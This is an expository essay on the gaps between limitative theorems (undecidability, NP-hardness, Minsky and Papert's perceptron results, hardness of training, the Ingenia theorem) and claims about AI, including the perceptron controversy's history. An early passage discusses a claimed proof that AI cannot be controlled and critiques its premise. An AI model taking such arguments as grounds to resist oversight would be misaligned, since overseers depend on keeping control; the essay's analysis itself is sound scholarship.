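# Recurring gaps between limitative theorems and conclusions about AI

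## What a limitative theorem states and how a conclusion about AI is drawn from it

A limitative theorem is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, some task is impossible, undecidable, intractable (possible in principle but requiring too much computation) or subject to an unavoidable trade-off. The classic example is Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Such theorems entered arguments about learning machines in the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the perceptron, an early learning machine, could compute. Since then people have used them to argue that machine learning will fail and, more recently, that nobody can make AI safe.

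Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list 44 named results and sort them by mechanism into five groups: limits of deduction, like Turing's; limits of induction, where finite experience fits too many rules; limits of indistinguishability, where different hidden causes produce the same data; trade-offs between goals; and shortages of computing resources. They mark several entries as unproved, including Goodhart's law, on the trouble with using a measurable stand-in for success. They mark the "uncontrollability of AI", a result of Yampolskiy's own, as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and they point out that its proof would equally show that nobody can control a human being, or even themselves.

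### Theorem, bridge premise, conclusion

An argument from a limitative theorem to a conclusion about real AI systems also needs a bridge premise, which is the claim that a real system meets the theorem's assumptions in the sense the conclusion requires. This premise is unproved and often unstated.

The uncontrollability theorem concerns "explicit" control, in which a machine carries out every order literally, and its proof constructs orders that refer to themselves paradoxically. The conclusion drawn from it is that humanity cannot stay safely in charge of a superior intelligence. This follows only with the added premise that staying in charge requires literal obedience to every possible order, including paradoxical ones. Few people would accept that premise if it were stated explicitly. Even a flawless, computer-checked proof of the theorem does not support the premise, because the premise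 is a claim about machines and about what words like "control" and "safe" should mean.

Sometimes the theorem and the conclusion sound so alike that the bridge premise is easy to miss. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, gives an example. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that systems like today's language models cannot learn human-level intelligence from data. According to Guerzhoy, they proved that, given standard assumptions, there are functions such systems cannot learn. The proof does not address whether human language use is one of those functions.

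### The order of "for all" and "there exists"

Much of the trouble comes from small words. Compare two sentences about a verifier, meaning a program that judges other programs:

- For every verifier there is a program that it misjudges.
- There is a program that every verifier misjudges.

Turing's method proves a sentence of the first kind. For any verifier V that is supposed to report whether a program stops, one can write a program D that runs V on D's own text and then does the opposite of what V answers. If V answers "stops", D loops forever, and if V answers "runs forever", D stops. So V gives either the wrong answer about D or no answer at all. Since this holds for every verifier, the question of whether a program stops is *undecidable*, meaning that no single program always finishes and answers it correctly for every input. But D is built from V, so another verifier may answer correctly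 about D and fail only on a program built from that other verifier.

The second sentence is false. Any single program either stops or runs forever, so if one verifier always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs forever", one of them is right about that program. Perhaps nobody knows which, and that can be a serious difficulty, but Turing's theorem describes a different one. For any finite collection of programs, some lookup table gives all the right answers. So an undecidability proof leaves open the possibility that, for each system people care about, some method of checking works.

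### Satisfiability, hard and easy

The same caution applies to proofs that a problem is solvable but requires a great deal of computation. The standard example is *satisfiability*. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", such as "x or not-y or z". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to the variables makes every clause true.

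NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Basu and Sabin (2026) illustrate this with a Sudoku puzzle in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. P is the class of problems that a program can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no fast method solves all its instances unless P equals NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and it remains so with only three variables per clause, a version known as 3-SAT.

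The difficulty disappears when each clause has two variables. Suppose a mapmaker must print each town's name either to the left or to the right of its dot, without overlaps. If Ashby's label on the right would collide with Barton's on the left, that gives the clause "Ashby left or Barton right", and every other possible collision gives a clause of the same shape. A program can start by putting Ashby's label on the right and making every move this forces. Barton must go right, which may force Corby left, and so on. If the forced moves end without a collision, the program can keep all of those placements for good, because they satisfy every clause they touch and leave the other clauses unchanged. If there is a collision, it tries Ashby on the left. If that also fails, no layout exists. The program never has to revisit an earlier town, and refined versions of the method take time proportional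 to the length of the formula.

With three variables per clause, the chain of forced values stops. Making one variable false leaves an "or" of two others, which forces neither. The program has to try one and may have to come back later to try the other, and the number of combinations can double with each such choice.

Consider the argument "placing these labels is a satisfiability problem, satisfiability is NP-complete, so no program will do it quickly". The theorem is true, but the conclusion is false because the bridge premise, that this instance is as hard as the whole class, fails. It fails because of a structural fact about the instance that Cook's theorem does not cover. We cannot infer from NP-completeness how long an instance will take without knowing its structure.

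The example also shows the difference between a *sufficient condition*, which guarantees a result, and a *necessary condition*, without which the result cannot occur. Having two variables per clause is sufficient for a fast solution but not necessary, since programs also quickly solve formulas with clauses of any length if each clause contains at most one variable without a "not".

NP-hardness concerns *worst-case difficulty*, the cost on the hardest input of each size. *Average-case difficulty* is the expected cost over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, the simplest form of quicksort, a sorting method, needs about n² steps on a badly ordered list of n items but only about n log n on a shuffled one. An average-case claim means little without a stated distribution, and nobody has a good description of the distribution of tasks AI systems face. Guerzhoy lists the gap between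 worst and average case among the usual reasons that formal arguments against language models, even precisely stated ones, remain far from proof.

### Bounds and growth

An *upper bound* on the number of steps needed to solve a problem shows that some method solves it within that number. A *lower bound* shows that no method of a stated kind can solve it in fewer. Occasionally the two meet. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n raised to some exponent, and for over fifty years nobody knew the smallest possible exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that the AI company OpenAI has proved it to be exactly 9/4, with an upper bound in October 2026 and a matching lower bound in November.

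More often, the lower and upper bounds are far apart. The permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers is a sum like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, for circuits that only add and multiply, the best known lower bound on the size needed to compute it grows faster than any power of n but slower than exponentially, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. The upper bound shows only that a certain size is enough, and the size required could be far smaller.

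*Asymptotic growth* is how the resources a computation needs increase as its input grows without limit, ignoring constant factors. It can be a poor guide to the resources needed at any particular input size. For example, the problem 3SUM asks whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced this to n^1.9992 with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered. This was a major theoretical advance, but, ignoring constant factors, it saves only about one per cent of the time on a list of a million numbers and would halve the time only on a list of more than 10^376 numbers.

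### Results that depend on an unproved assumption

"Satisfiability has no fast general method" is a *conditional* result. It holds if P is not equal to NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has publicly settled, as Basu and Sabin reported in late November 2026. That week, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a closely related statement, that VP is not equal to VNP. This amounts to saying that no add-and-multiply circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains why this result does not settle whether P equals NP. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a limit on algebraic circuits need not apply to ordinary circuits.

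An unproved assumption can be widely believed and still be wrong. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note that Gasarch wrote about two years earlier. In it, Gasarch wrote that the belief that 3SUM needs about n² steps was widely held, and agreed with it. Gasarch thought there were better reasons to believe that P differs from NP, because a fast method for satisfiability would bring fast methods for every problem in NP, and 3SUM had no comparable theorem. Neither belief had been proved, and one of them has since turned out to be wrong.

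The exponential-time hypothesis held that every method for the satisfiability problem 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and so did Anthropic. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and the practical gain is doubtful. OpenAI's method takes 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is one and the logarithms are to base two, the exponent at a million variables is still about 0.97n, compared with n for trying every possibility.

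Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. Those results are now unsupported, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of the hypothesis does not make them false.

### Five recurring gaps

Arguments from a limitative theorem to a conclusion about AI tend to fail at the bridge premise, usually in one of five ways.

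- *Worst case read as typical case*: the proof shows that some instance is hard, and the argument assumes that the instances we meet are hard.
- *One architecture read as all architectures*: a limit on one kind of machine, such as the perceptron, becomes a limit on every machine of a wider family.
- *Upper bound read as necessary condition*: someone proves that a certain number of examples is enough for learning, and others take that number to be required.
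- *Asymptotic read as practical*: the argument applies a result about unbounded size, time or inputs to the sizes and frequencies met in use.
- *Arbitrary programs read as designed ones*: a limit on handling every possible program, goal or policy (a rule for what an agent does in each state), of the sort that Rice's theorem sets for programs, becomes a limit on the ones people build or train.

When an argument has one of these gaps, its conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The conclusion may still be true, and a different argument may establish it.

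That happened in computational geometry this autumn. The problem is to decide whether a rod can move from one position to another in a plane with n obstacles. Known programs take roughly n² steps, and since the 1990s the argument that no program could do much better had rested on the assumption that 3SUM is hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then published their algorithm, which made that argument "vacuous", as *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) puts it. The deduction was still valid, but its premise no longer held, so a much faster method might exist. Fischer then derived the same limit from a different unproved assumption, about how long it takes to find evenly spaced numbers in a set, with almost no change to the old proof.

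## Minsky and Papert's theorems on perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark 1 perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images. It had a "retina" of 400 input points, 512 association units that were each wired to at most 40 of those points, and eight output units. Training kept this wiring fixed and changed only the weight of each association unit's contribution to an output. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights does a task, training will find such a setting in a finite number of steps.

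That result does not show which tasks have such a setting. Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question. Their answers became the best-known limitative theorems about learning machines, and the standard example of results about one architecture being read as results about all architectures.

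### A weighted vote over local predicates

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, treat a figure X as a set of black points on a retina R. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no function of the figure, worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perceptron has a stock of simple predicates φ₁, φ₂ and so on, gives each a weight α, and answers yes exactly when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. So far the definition excludes nothing, because one of the simple predicates could be the answer itself. Minsky and Papert therefore required the simple predicates to be local. A perceptron has *order* k if none of them depends on more than k points, and the order of a task is the smallest k with which some perceptron can do it.

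Some tasks that look global have a low order. A figure is not convex if two black points have a white point midway between them. A perceptron can check every pair of points and their midpoint, give each violation a weight of minus one, and accept the figure if the total stays above minus one. Each check involves only three points, so convexity has order at most three.

### Parity and connectedness

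The parity predicate is true when the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of points in the retina, so a perceptron that computes it must have at least one simple predicate that depends on every point. To compute parity, the Mark 1 would have needed a unit wired to all 400 points.

1. Call a predicate a *mask* if it is worth 1 exactly when all the points in some set are black. One can rewrite any predicate that depends on k points as a weighted sum of masks with at most k points each. For example, "exactly one of x and y is black" is x + y − 2xy.
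2. Rearranging the points never changes parity. So one can average the weights of a working perceptron over all rearrangements and get another working perceptron, in which all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. If n points are black, the number of j-point masks worth 1 is the number of ways to choose j things from n, which is a polynomial in n of degree j. The whole vote is then a polynomial in n of degree at most k.
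4. This polynomial must lie at or below the threshold when n is 0, above it when n is 1, at or below it when n is 2, and so on up to the size of the retina. It changes sides once for every point on the retina, and a polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times. So k is at least the number of points.

Parity also requires very large weights. Suppose a perceptron built from masks must score figures with an odd number of points above 2 and those with an even number below 0. Minsky and Papert showed that the average weight of its n-point masks must exceed 2ⁿ in magnitude, which is over a million for 20 points. They calculated that storing all the weights takes twice as many bits as listing every figure with an even number of points.

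Connectedness is the question of whether the black points form a single piece. Its order also grows without limit as the retina grows. According to Minsky and Papert, the simple predicates on a retina of 100 by 100 points would each have to depend on many hundreds of points.

They give a short proof for a related kind of perceptron, in which each simple predicate covers only a small patch of the retina. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. To classify the figure correctly, each change alone must lift the vote above the threshold. Because no patch covers both ends, making both changes adds the two increases. The vote then ends up even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

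### Exclusive-or with one unit and with three

The same clash appears in the smallest possible case. *Exclusive-or* is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so it is parity on a retina of two points. Suppose a single threshold unit computes it by firing when ax + by > θ. The four possible inputs then require that

- 0 ≤ θ, since the unit must stay silent on (0, 0);
- a > θ, since it must fire on (1, 0);
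- b > θ, since it must fire on (0, 1);
- a + b ≤ θ, since it must stay silent on (1, 1).

Adding the second and third lines gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no weights satisfy all the inequalities.

A network with two *hidden units* between the inputs and the output can compute XOR. The first hidden unit fires when x + y > 0.5, the second fires when x + y > 1.5, and the output unit fires when the first unit's output minus the second's exceeds 0.5.

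| x, y | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | First minus second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Copies of this small network can compute parity on a retina of any size. They are arranged like a knockout tournament, where each copy takes two values and passes on their exclusive-or. The Mark 1's 400 points require 399 copies in nine rounds, and no unit has more than two inputs. With the added layers, no unit needs to be wired to the whole retina. The parity theorem is still true, because it concerns a single vote over local predicates.

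### What the book proved and what it guessed

People who built such machines already knew most of this. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of those involved, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins added that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function. Rosenblatt had also listed separating a figure from its background, a task closely related to determining connectedness, among the perceptron's most baffling problems.

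Nobody had a good way to train the extra layers. When an output was wrong, the correct value for the output unit was known, but nobody could say what a hidden unit should have done. Bernard Widrow, who led a group at Stanford, told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

The theorems in *Perceptrons* cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The book contains little about machines with several such layers beyond one paragraph near the end, which Olazaran reproduces. In it, Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to these machines. They invited others to explain or refute "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful convergence theorem. They presented this judgement as a conjecture, and it was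 mainly about learning, since layered networks were already known to be able to compute the functions in question.

The theorems are sound, but the conclusion that "neural networks will fail" depends on a further premise, which Minsky and Papert offer only as a hunch. They said that the limits applied to a particular kind of machine, and remarked that quite simple programs on ordinary computers could recognise all the patterns they had discussed. But they were hardly neutral. In their introduction they dismiss most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", and they later acknowledged that they had wanted to stop money and effort going into misleading applications.

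### How people took the result

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, describes how people interpreted the proofs as showing that neural networks could make no further progress and that the field had to abandon them. A 1988 study by DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows how easily this inference went unnoticed. As Olazaran quotes it, Minsky and Papert had pointed out that the perceptron could not solve problems like exclusive-or, "whereupon it and neural network research in general were largely abandoned" by the agency. The theorem supports at most abandoning the perceptron, not neural network research in general.

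David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that no enthusiast would call the simple perceptron typical. Its builders saw it as "a temporary handhold", he argued, but Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design. Block was right that the simple perceptron differed from what its builders were working towards, but he could only hope for a method of training larger networks. He added that people cannot see parity either, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That is a fair point about perceptrons as models of human vision, but a weak defence of them as useful machines.

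Historians dispute how far the book itself caused the collapse of neural-network research. Minsky readily took credit in 1981, saying of the thousands of earlier papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, also recalled the dampening effect of Minsky and Papert's hostility.

The dates in Olazaran's thesis suggest that neural-network research was already declining before the book appeared. Widrow's group had turned to adaptive antennas and filters by the mid-1960s, mostly because it could not train layered networks. Another leading group, at the Stanford Research Institute, stopped when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, but a former official at the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger sums well before the book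 appeared. Meanwhile, the growth of American science funding had slowed, and DARPA's predecessor ARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols according to rules.

This does not entirely clear Minsky and Papert of responsibility, since many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Olazaran calls the book the "last push", which seems about right. The field was already struggling with a real technical problem, and the theorems gave a respectable justification to people who had other reasons to leave or to fund something else.

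Papert later gave a different account in *One AI or Many?*, where he mocks the standard history as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, Papert says that AI researchers, looking for universal mechanisms, were almost bound to take the book as a proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. Olazaran reads this as a tactical retreat when neural networks were back in fashion. It may have been, but Papert accurately describes the inference people had drawn.

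### Back-propagation and the 1988 reply

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the missing training method, back-propagation, in 1986. Paul Werbos had developed an equivalent technique in the 1970s but had interested few others in it. The key change was a small one in how units respond to their input. The old units switched abruptly from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually had no effect. Rumelhart and colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, which makes it possible to calculate how much each weight contributes to the final error.

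The calculation runs backwards through the network. In its simplest form, an output unit that gives o when the target is t gets the error signal o(1 − o)(t − o). A hidden unit with output o gets o(1 − o) times the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads into and the output of the unit it comes from. Repeating this many times gradually reduces the total error. This procedure is called gradient descent, or "hill-climbing" when success is pictured as uphill.

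Unlike Rosenblatt's method, this one is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. It can stop at a *local minimum*, where any small change to the weights makes the result worse, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this, but reported that in practice the method found solutions "in virtually every case". They concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge.

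Minsky and Papert disagreed in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, published in 1988. Olazaran quotes the core of their reply, which was that back-propagation was merely a particular way to compute a gradient and did nothing to escape the known limits of hill-climbing. They wrote that virtually nobody had proved anything about which problems it could solve efficiently and dependably. Because it could miss a solution that existed, they considered it in one narrow sense weaker than the old perceptron procedure. They added that hill-climbing had always worked on easy problems and almost always become impractical on larger and more complicated ones, and they feared that part of the method's reputation came from people who had not seen this happen. In 1969 they had already warned against experiments that ignored what would go wrong "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

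The mathematical part of this reply is correct. Back-propagation only computes a gradient, it can fail to find a solution that exists, and a few dozen successful experiments on small networks could not establish that it would work in general. Later proofs that training a multilayer network is NP-hard in the worst case also support the reply. Minsky and Papert were also right to separate what a network can represent from what it can learn. Guerzhoy finds that many current arguments against language models, when stated precisely, are about learning, even when they seem to be about what the models can represent.

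The forecast about scale has failed. Today's language models have many layers and billions of weights, and their developers train them by gradient descent with back-propagation. None of Minsky and Papert's theorems ruled this out. They extrapolated from decades of experience with hill-climbing on other problems, which was reasonable evidence in 1988. The optimists had no theorem either. When DARPA decided to fund neural networks again that year, its deputy director of research called the programme a gamble and conceded that existing theory could not support the belief that large networks would do well on large problems.

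The gamble succeeded without the theory Minsky and Papert had asked for, which would explain which learning methods work on which kinds of problem, and why. In the foreword to the book's 2017 reissue, Bottou (2017) suggests that research on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, is probably still missing something Minsky and Papert understood.

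## Proofs that learning is computationally intractable

At least one theorem about the difficulty of training existed by 1988, when Minsky and Papert complained that virtually nobody had proved anything about which problems back-propagation could solve efficiently. In 1987 J. Stephen Judd, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts, had studied what became known as the *loading problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given network has any weights with which it classifies every example in a labelled list correctly. Judd proved that this problem is NP-complete, and that it remains so if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

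Judd's hard instances used irregularly wired networks whose number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs, so small, regularly wired networks might still have been easy to train. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) proved that training is NP-complete even for one such network. It has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and three threshold units. Two hidden units each receive all the inputs, and the output unit receives only the outputs of the hidden units. An instance is a list of examples, at most a constant multiple of n in number, each labelled positive or negative. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify all of them correctly.

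### From committees to training examples

The proof is a *reduction*. It turns any instance of a problem that is already known to be NP-complete into a list of training examples, so a fast training method would also solve the older problem. Blum and Rivest start from *set splitting*. Suppose a club has several committees, and its secretary wants to divide the members into two teams so that no committee falls entirely within one team. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete. The translation gives each member one input and produces these examples:

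- the example with every input at 0, labelled positive;
- for each member, the example with only that member's input at 1, labelled negative;
- for each committee, the example with 1s for exactly its members, labelled positive.

If the members are a, b and c and the committees are {a, b} and {b, c}, the positive examples are 000, 110 and 011, and the negative ones are 100, 010 and 001. Putting b on one team and a and c on the other splits both committees, and the weights follow directly from this split. One hidden unit fires when 3a − b + 3c > −½, which excludes only 010. The other fires when −a + 3b − c > −½, which excludes only 100 and 001. The two units fire together on exactly the positive examples, so the output unit only needs to compute "and".

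Conversely, weights that fit the examples in this way give a division into teams. Each single-member example is negative, so at least one hidden unit does not fire on it, and that unit determines the member's team. If a whole committee were in one team, the same unit would not fire on any of its members' single-member examples. Since the unit fires when every input is 0, each member's weight must be negative enough to stop it from firing, and adding the weights together lowers the total further. The unit would therefore not fire on the committee's own example either, and the network would misclassify that positive example.

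The output unit might combine the hidden units with a function other than "and", such as "or". Blum and Rivest rule this out by adding three inputs and six examples that only a network using "and" can fit.

The theorem assumes that the network is fixed before the examples arrive, that the number of inputs can grow, that the examples can encode any list of committees, and that the network must fit every example. Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or input encoding might make the same training problem easy. But they also wrote that their result implied that incremental methods like back-propagation "are likely to run slowly". This treats the worst case as typical, since the proof shows only that any fast method fails on some lists of examples. The inference was tempting because back-propagation did run very slowly in 1988.

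### Larger networks and easier data

People who train networks seldom need to know whether three units can fit their examples, which is the question Blum and Rivest studied, because if three can't, they use more. The question becomes trivial with one hidden unit per positive example, since such a network can fit any set of examples unless the same example appears with both labels. Each hidden threshold unit fires on exactly one positive example's pattern of 0s and 1s, and the network outputs yes when any of these units fires.

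Blum and Rivest show that training remains NP-complete for a three-unit network whose output is the exclusive-or of its hidden units, if the inputs can take three values. A single perceptron can fit any examples that this network can fit, provided it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. This works because the exclusive-or of two threshold units depends on whether two linear expressions have the same sign, and therefore on the sign of their product. That product is a weighted sum of single inputs and products of pairs. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, then finds the perceptron's weights in polynomial time. The perceptron needs about 80,000 inputs if there were originally 400. It may also fit examples that the small network cannot, so its success does not settle whether the small network could fit them, but this does not matter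 if the goal is only to classify the examples.

Adding hidden units does not always make training tractable. Blum and Rivest also proved hardness for networks with far more hidden units, such as n², when the output unit must compute "and". Training avoids this hardness only if the network is large relative to the number and arrangement of its examples.

The difficulty of training also depends on the data. If a single plane separates the positive examples from the negative ones, linear programming finds it quickly. If the number of inputs is fixed, training the three-unit network takes only polynomial time. Photographs and sentences have thousands of inputs and no single separating plane, but they are nothing like examples built from arbitrary committees. Nobody has fully described what makes them easier to learn from, and the main evidence that they are easier is that training on them works.

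Accepting an approximate fit helps in practice, but it does not remove the worst-case hardness. Judd's two-thirds result already covers some approximate fits. In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen and colleagues later proved that deciding whether any weights bring a network's total error below a given threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers expect that problem to be harder than anything in NP. Other proofs extended Blum and Rivest's result to some continuous units, although the problem is trivial for certain smooth units. So the worst-case results mostly grew stronger over the years in which training became routine. Engineers were solving a different problem, since they only need to reach an error low enough for their purpose, not to know the lowest error a given network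 could reach.

### Gradient descent in very wide networks

Back-propagation still had no counterpart to Rosenblatt's guarantee that training finds a solution. In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues provided a partial one by proving that gradient descent can fit a training set perfectly if the network is wide enough. Their network has one hidden layer of *rectified* units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The theorem requires random starting weights, small steps, squared error, and a training set in which no two inputs point in the same direction. The number of hidden units must also be at least on the order of N⁶/λ⁴, where N is the number of examples and λ is a positive number that is small when some inputs are nearly redundant.

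In a network this wide, each weight barely moves during training, because tiny changes in all the units add up to a large change in the output. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear model. The list r of errors on the N examples changes at a rate very close to −Hr, where H is a nearly constant N-by-N matrix. Up to a constant factor, λ is a lower limit on how fast any pattern of errors shrinks. The total squared error therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−λt) over training time t, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

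The theorem holds for any labels, so it covers Blum and Rivest's examples once each has an extra input fixed at 1, which ensures that no two point in the same direction. A wide enough network can therefore be trained on the same lists of examples that make a three-unit network hard to train. This does not contradict NP-completeness, because the wide network grows with the number of examples, while Blum and Rivest's stays at three units.

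For 1,000 examples, the required width is N⁶ = 10¹⁸ hidden units, even before dividing by λ⁴. Later proofs reduced the width and covered networks with many layers, but ordinary networks train successfully far outside the conditions of the original theorem. That theorem shows that worst-case hardness for small networks need not carry over to large ones, but it does not explain most of what happens in practice. A perfect fit to arbitrary labels is also no evidence that the network will classify new examples correctly.

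### Functions that are hard on average

Gradient descent also fails on typical instances of some learning problems. Suppose someone secretly picks a subset of 200 input bits and labels random inputs by whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd. The tournament of exclusive-or units that computes parity on a whole retina also works on a subset, so a small network can compute the rule, but finding the subset is difficult.

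Gradient descent gets almost no information about the secret subset. If the labels are written as +1 and −1, the gradient for each weight, averaged over all inputs, has two parts. One is the same for every secret subset, and the other is the average of the label multiplied by some quantity g. Because the labellings for different subsets are uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all 2²⁰⁰ labellings add up to at most the average of g². For a typical secret, the informative part of the gradient is therefore about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁻³⁰) times the size of g. Detecting it above sampling noise would take about 10⁶⁰ examples.

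The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* uses the analogy of a box that answers "warmer" or "colder" when someone presses a button. The box answers truthfully about once in 10³⁰ presses and otherwise guesses at random. The reader has to decide whether the box is worth a dollar.

Other methods learn the same rule easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves a few hundred such equations almost instantly. Elimination fails if some of the labels are flipped at random, and cryptographers have long assumed that no fast method works in that case. In 2022 Sitan Chen and colleagues proved a broader result, also under a cryptographic assumption. They showed that no polynomial-time method learns every network with two hidden layers, even from noise-free examples with Gaussian inputs.

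Training succeeds on photographs and text, but we cannot assume that it would succeed on every function a network can represent. For example, learning is probably intractable when the function comes from a network whose weights hide a cryptographic key.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) drew a far more ambitious conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They inferred that AI systems built in the next few decades would be "decoys", astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one coherent capacity of it.

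They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample freely from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation written as a string of n bits and b is something a person might do in it. Each situation s has a set B_s of human-like behaviours within the set B of all possible behaviours. The problem AI-by-Learning has two parts.

- *Given*: a size limit K and a way of sampling from D.
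- *Task*: find, with non-negligible probability, a program A of size at most K such that the probability of A(s) falling in B_s is at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) has to be *non-negligible*, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. So Dr. Ingenia has to beat chance only slightly, and only some of the time. The data are also free of error, any learning method is allowed, and a program that meets the requirement is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face worse conditions, which would make their problem at least as hard as this idealised one.

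The proof relies on a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 about a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance consists of a number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two cases holds:

- some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y from x; or
- no program of size at most k predicts y with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

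The task is to determine which. The cases are as far apart as they could be, since the second margin over chance is minute, yet telling them apart is NP-hard. The reduction then shows that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning would do it:

1. Treat each x as a "situation" and y as the "behaviour", and set the size limit K to k.
2. Run M several times on samples, and test each program it returns on fresh samples.
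3. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

In the first case a good program exists, so M will probably find one within a few runs. In the second no good program exists, so whatever M returns will fail the test. The test is quick, because tens of thousands of samples are enough to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from 50. A fast M would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues call the resulting statement the Ingenia Theorem.

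### The missing link to human behaviour

In the reduction, D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof therefore does not support the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution from which a program can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case the reduction would fail. If the method must handle every such distribution, the reduction works, but the theorem is about learning arbitrary functions from examples. Researchers had known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable, given standard assumptions.

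To test the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and nothing in the mathematics changes. The argument would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

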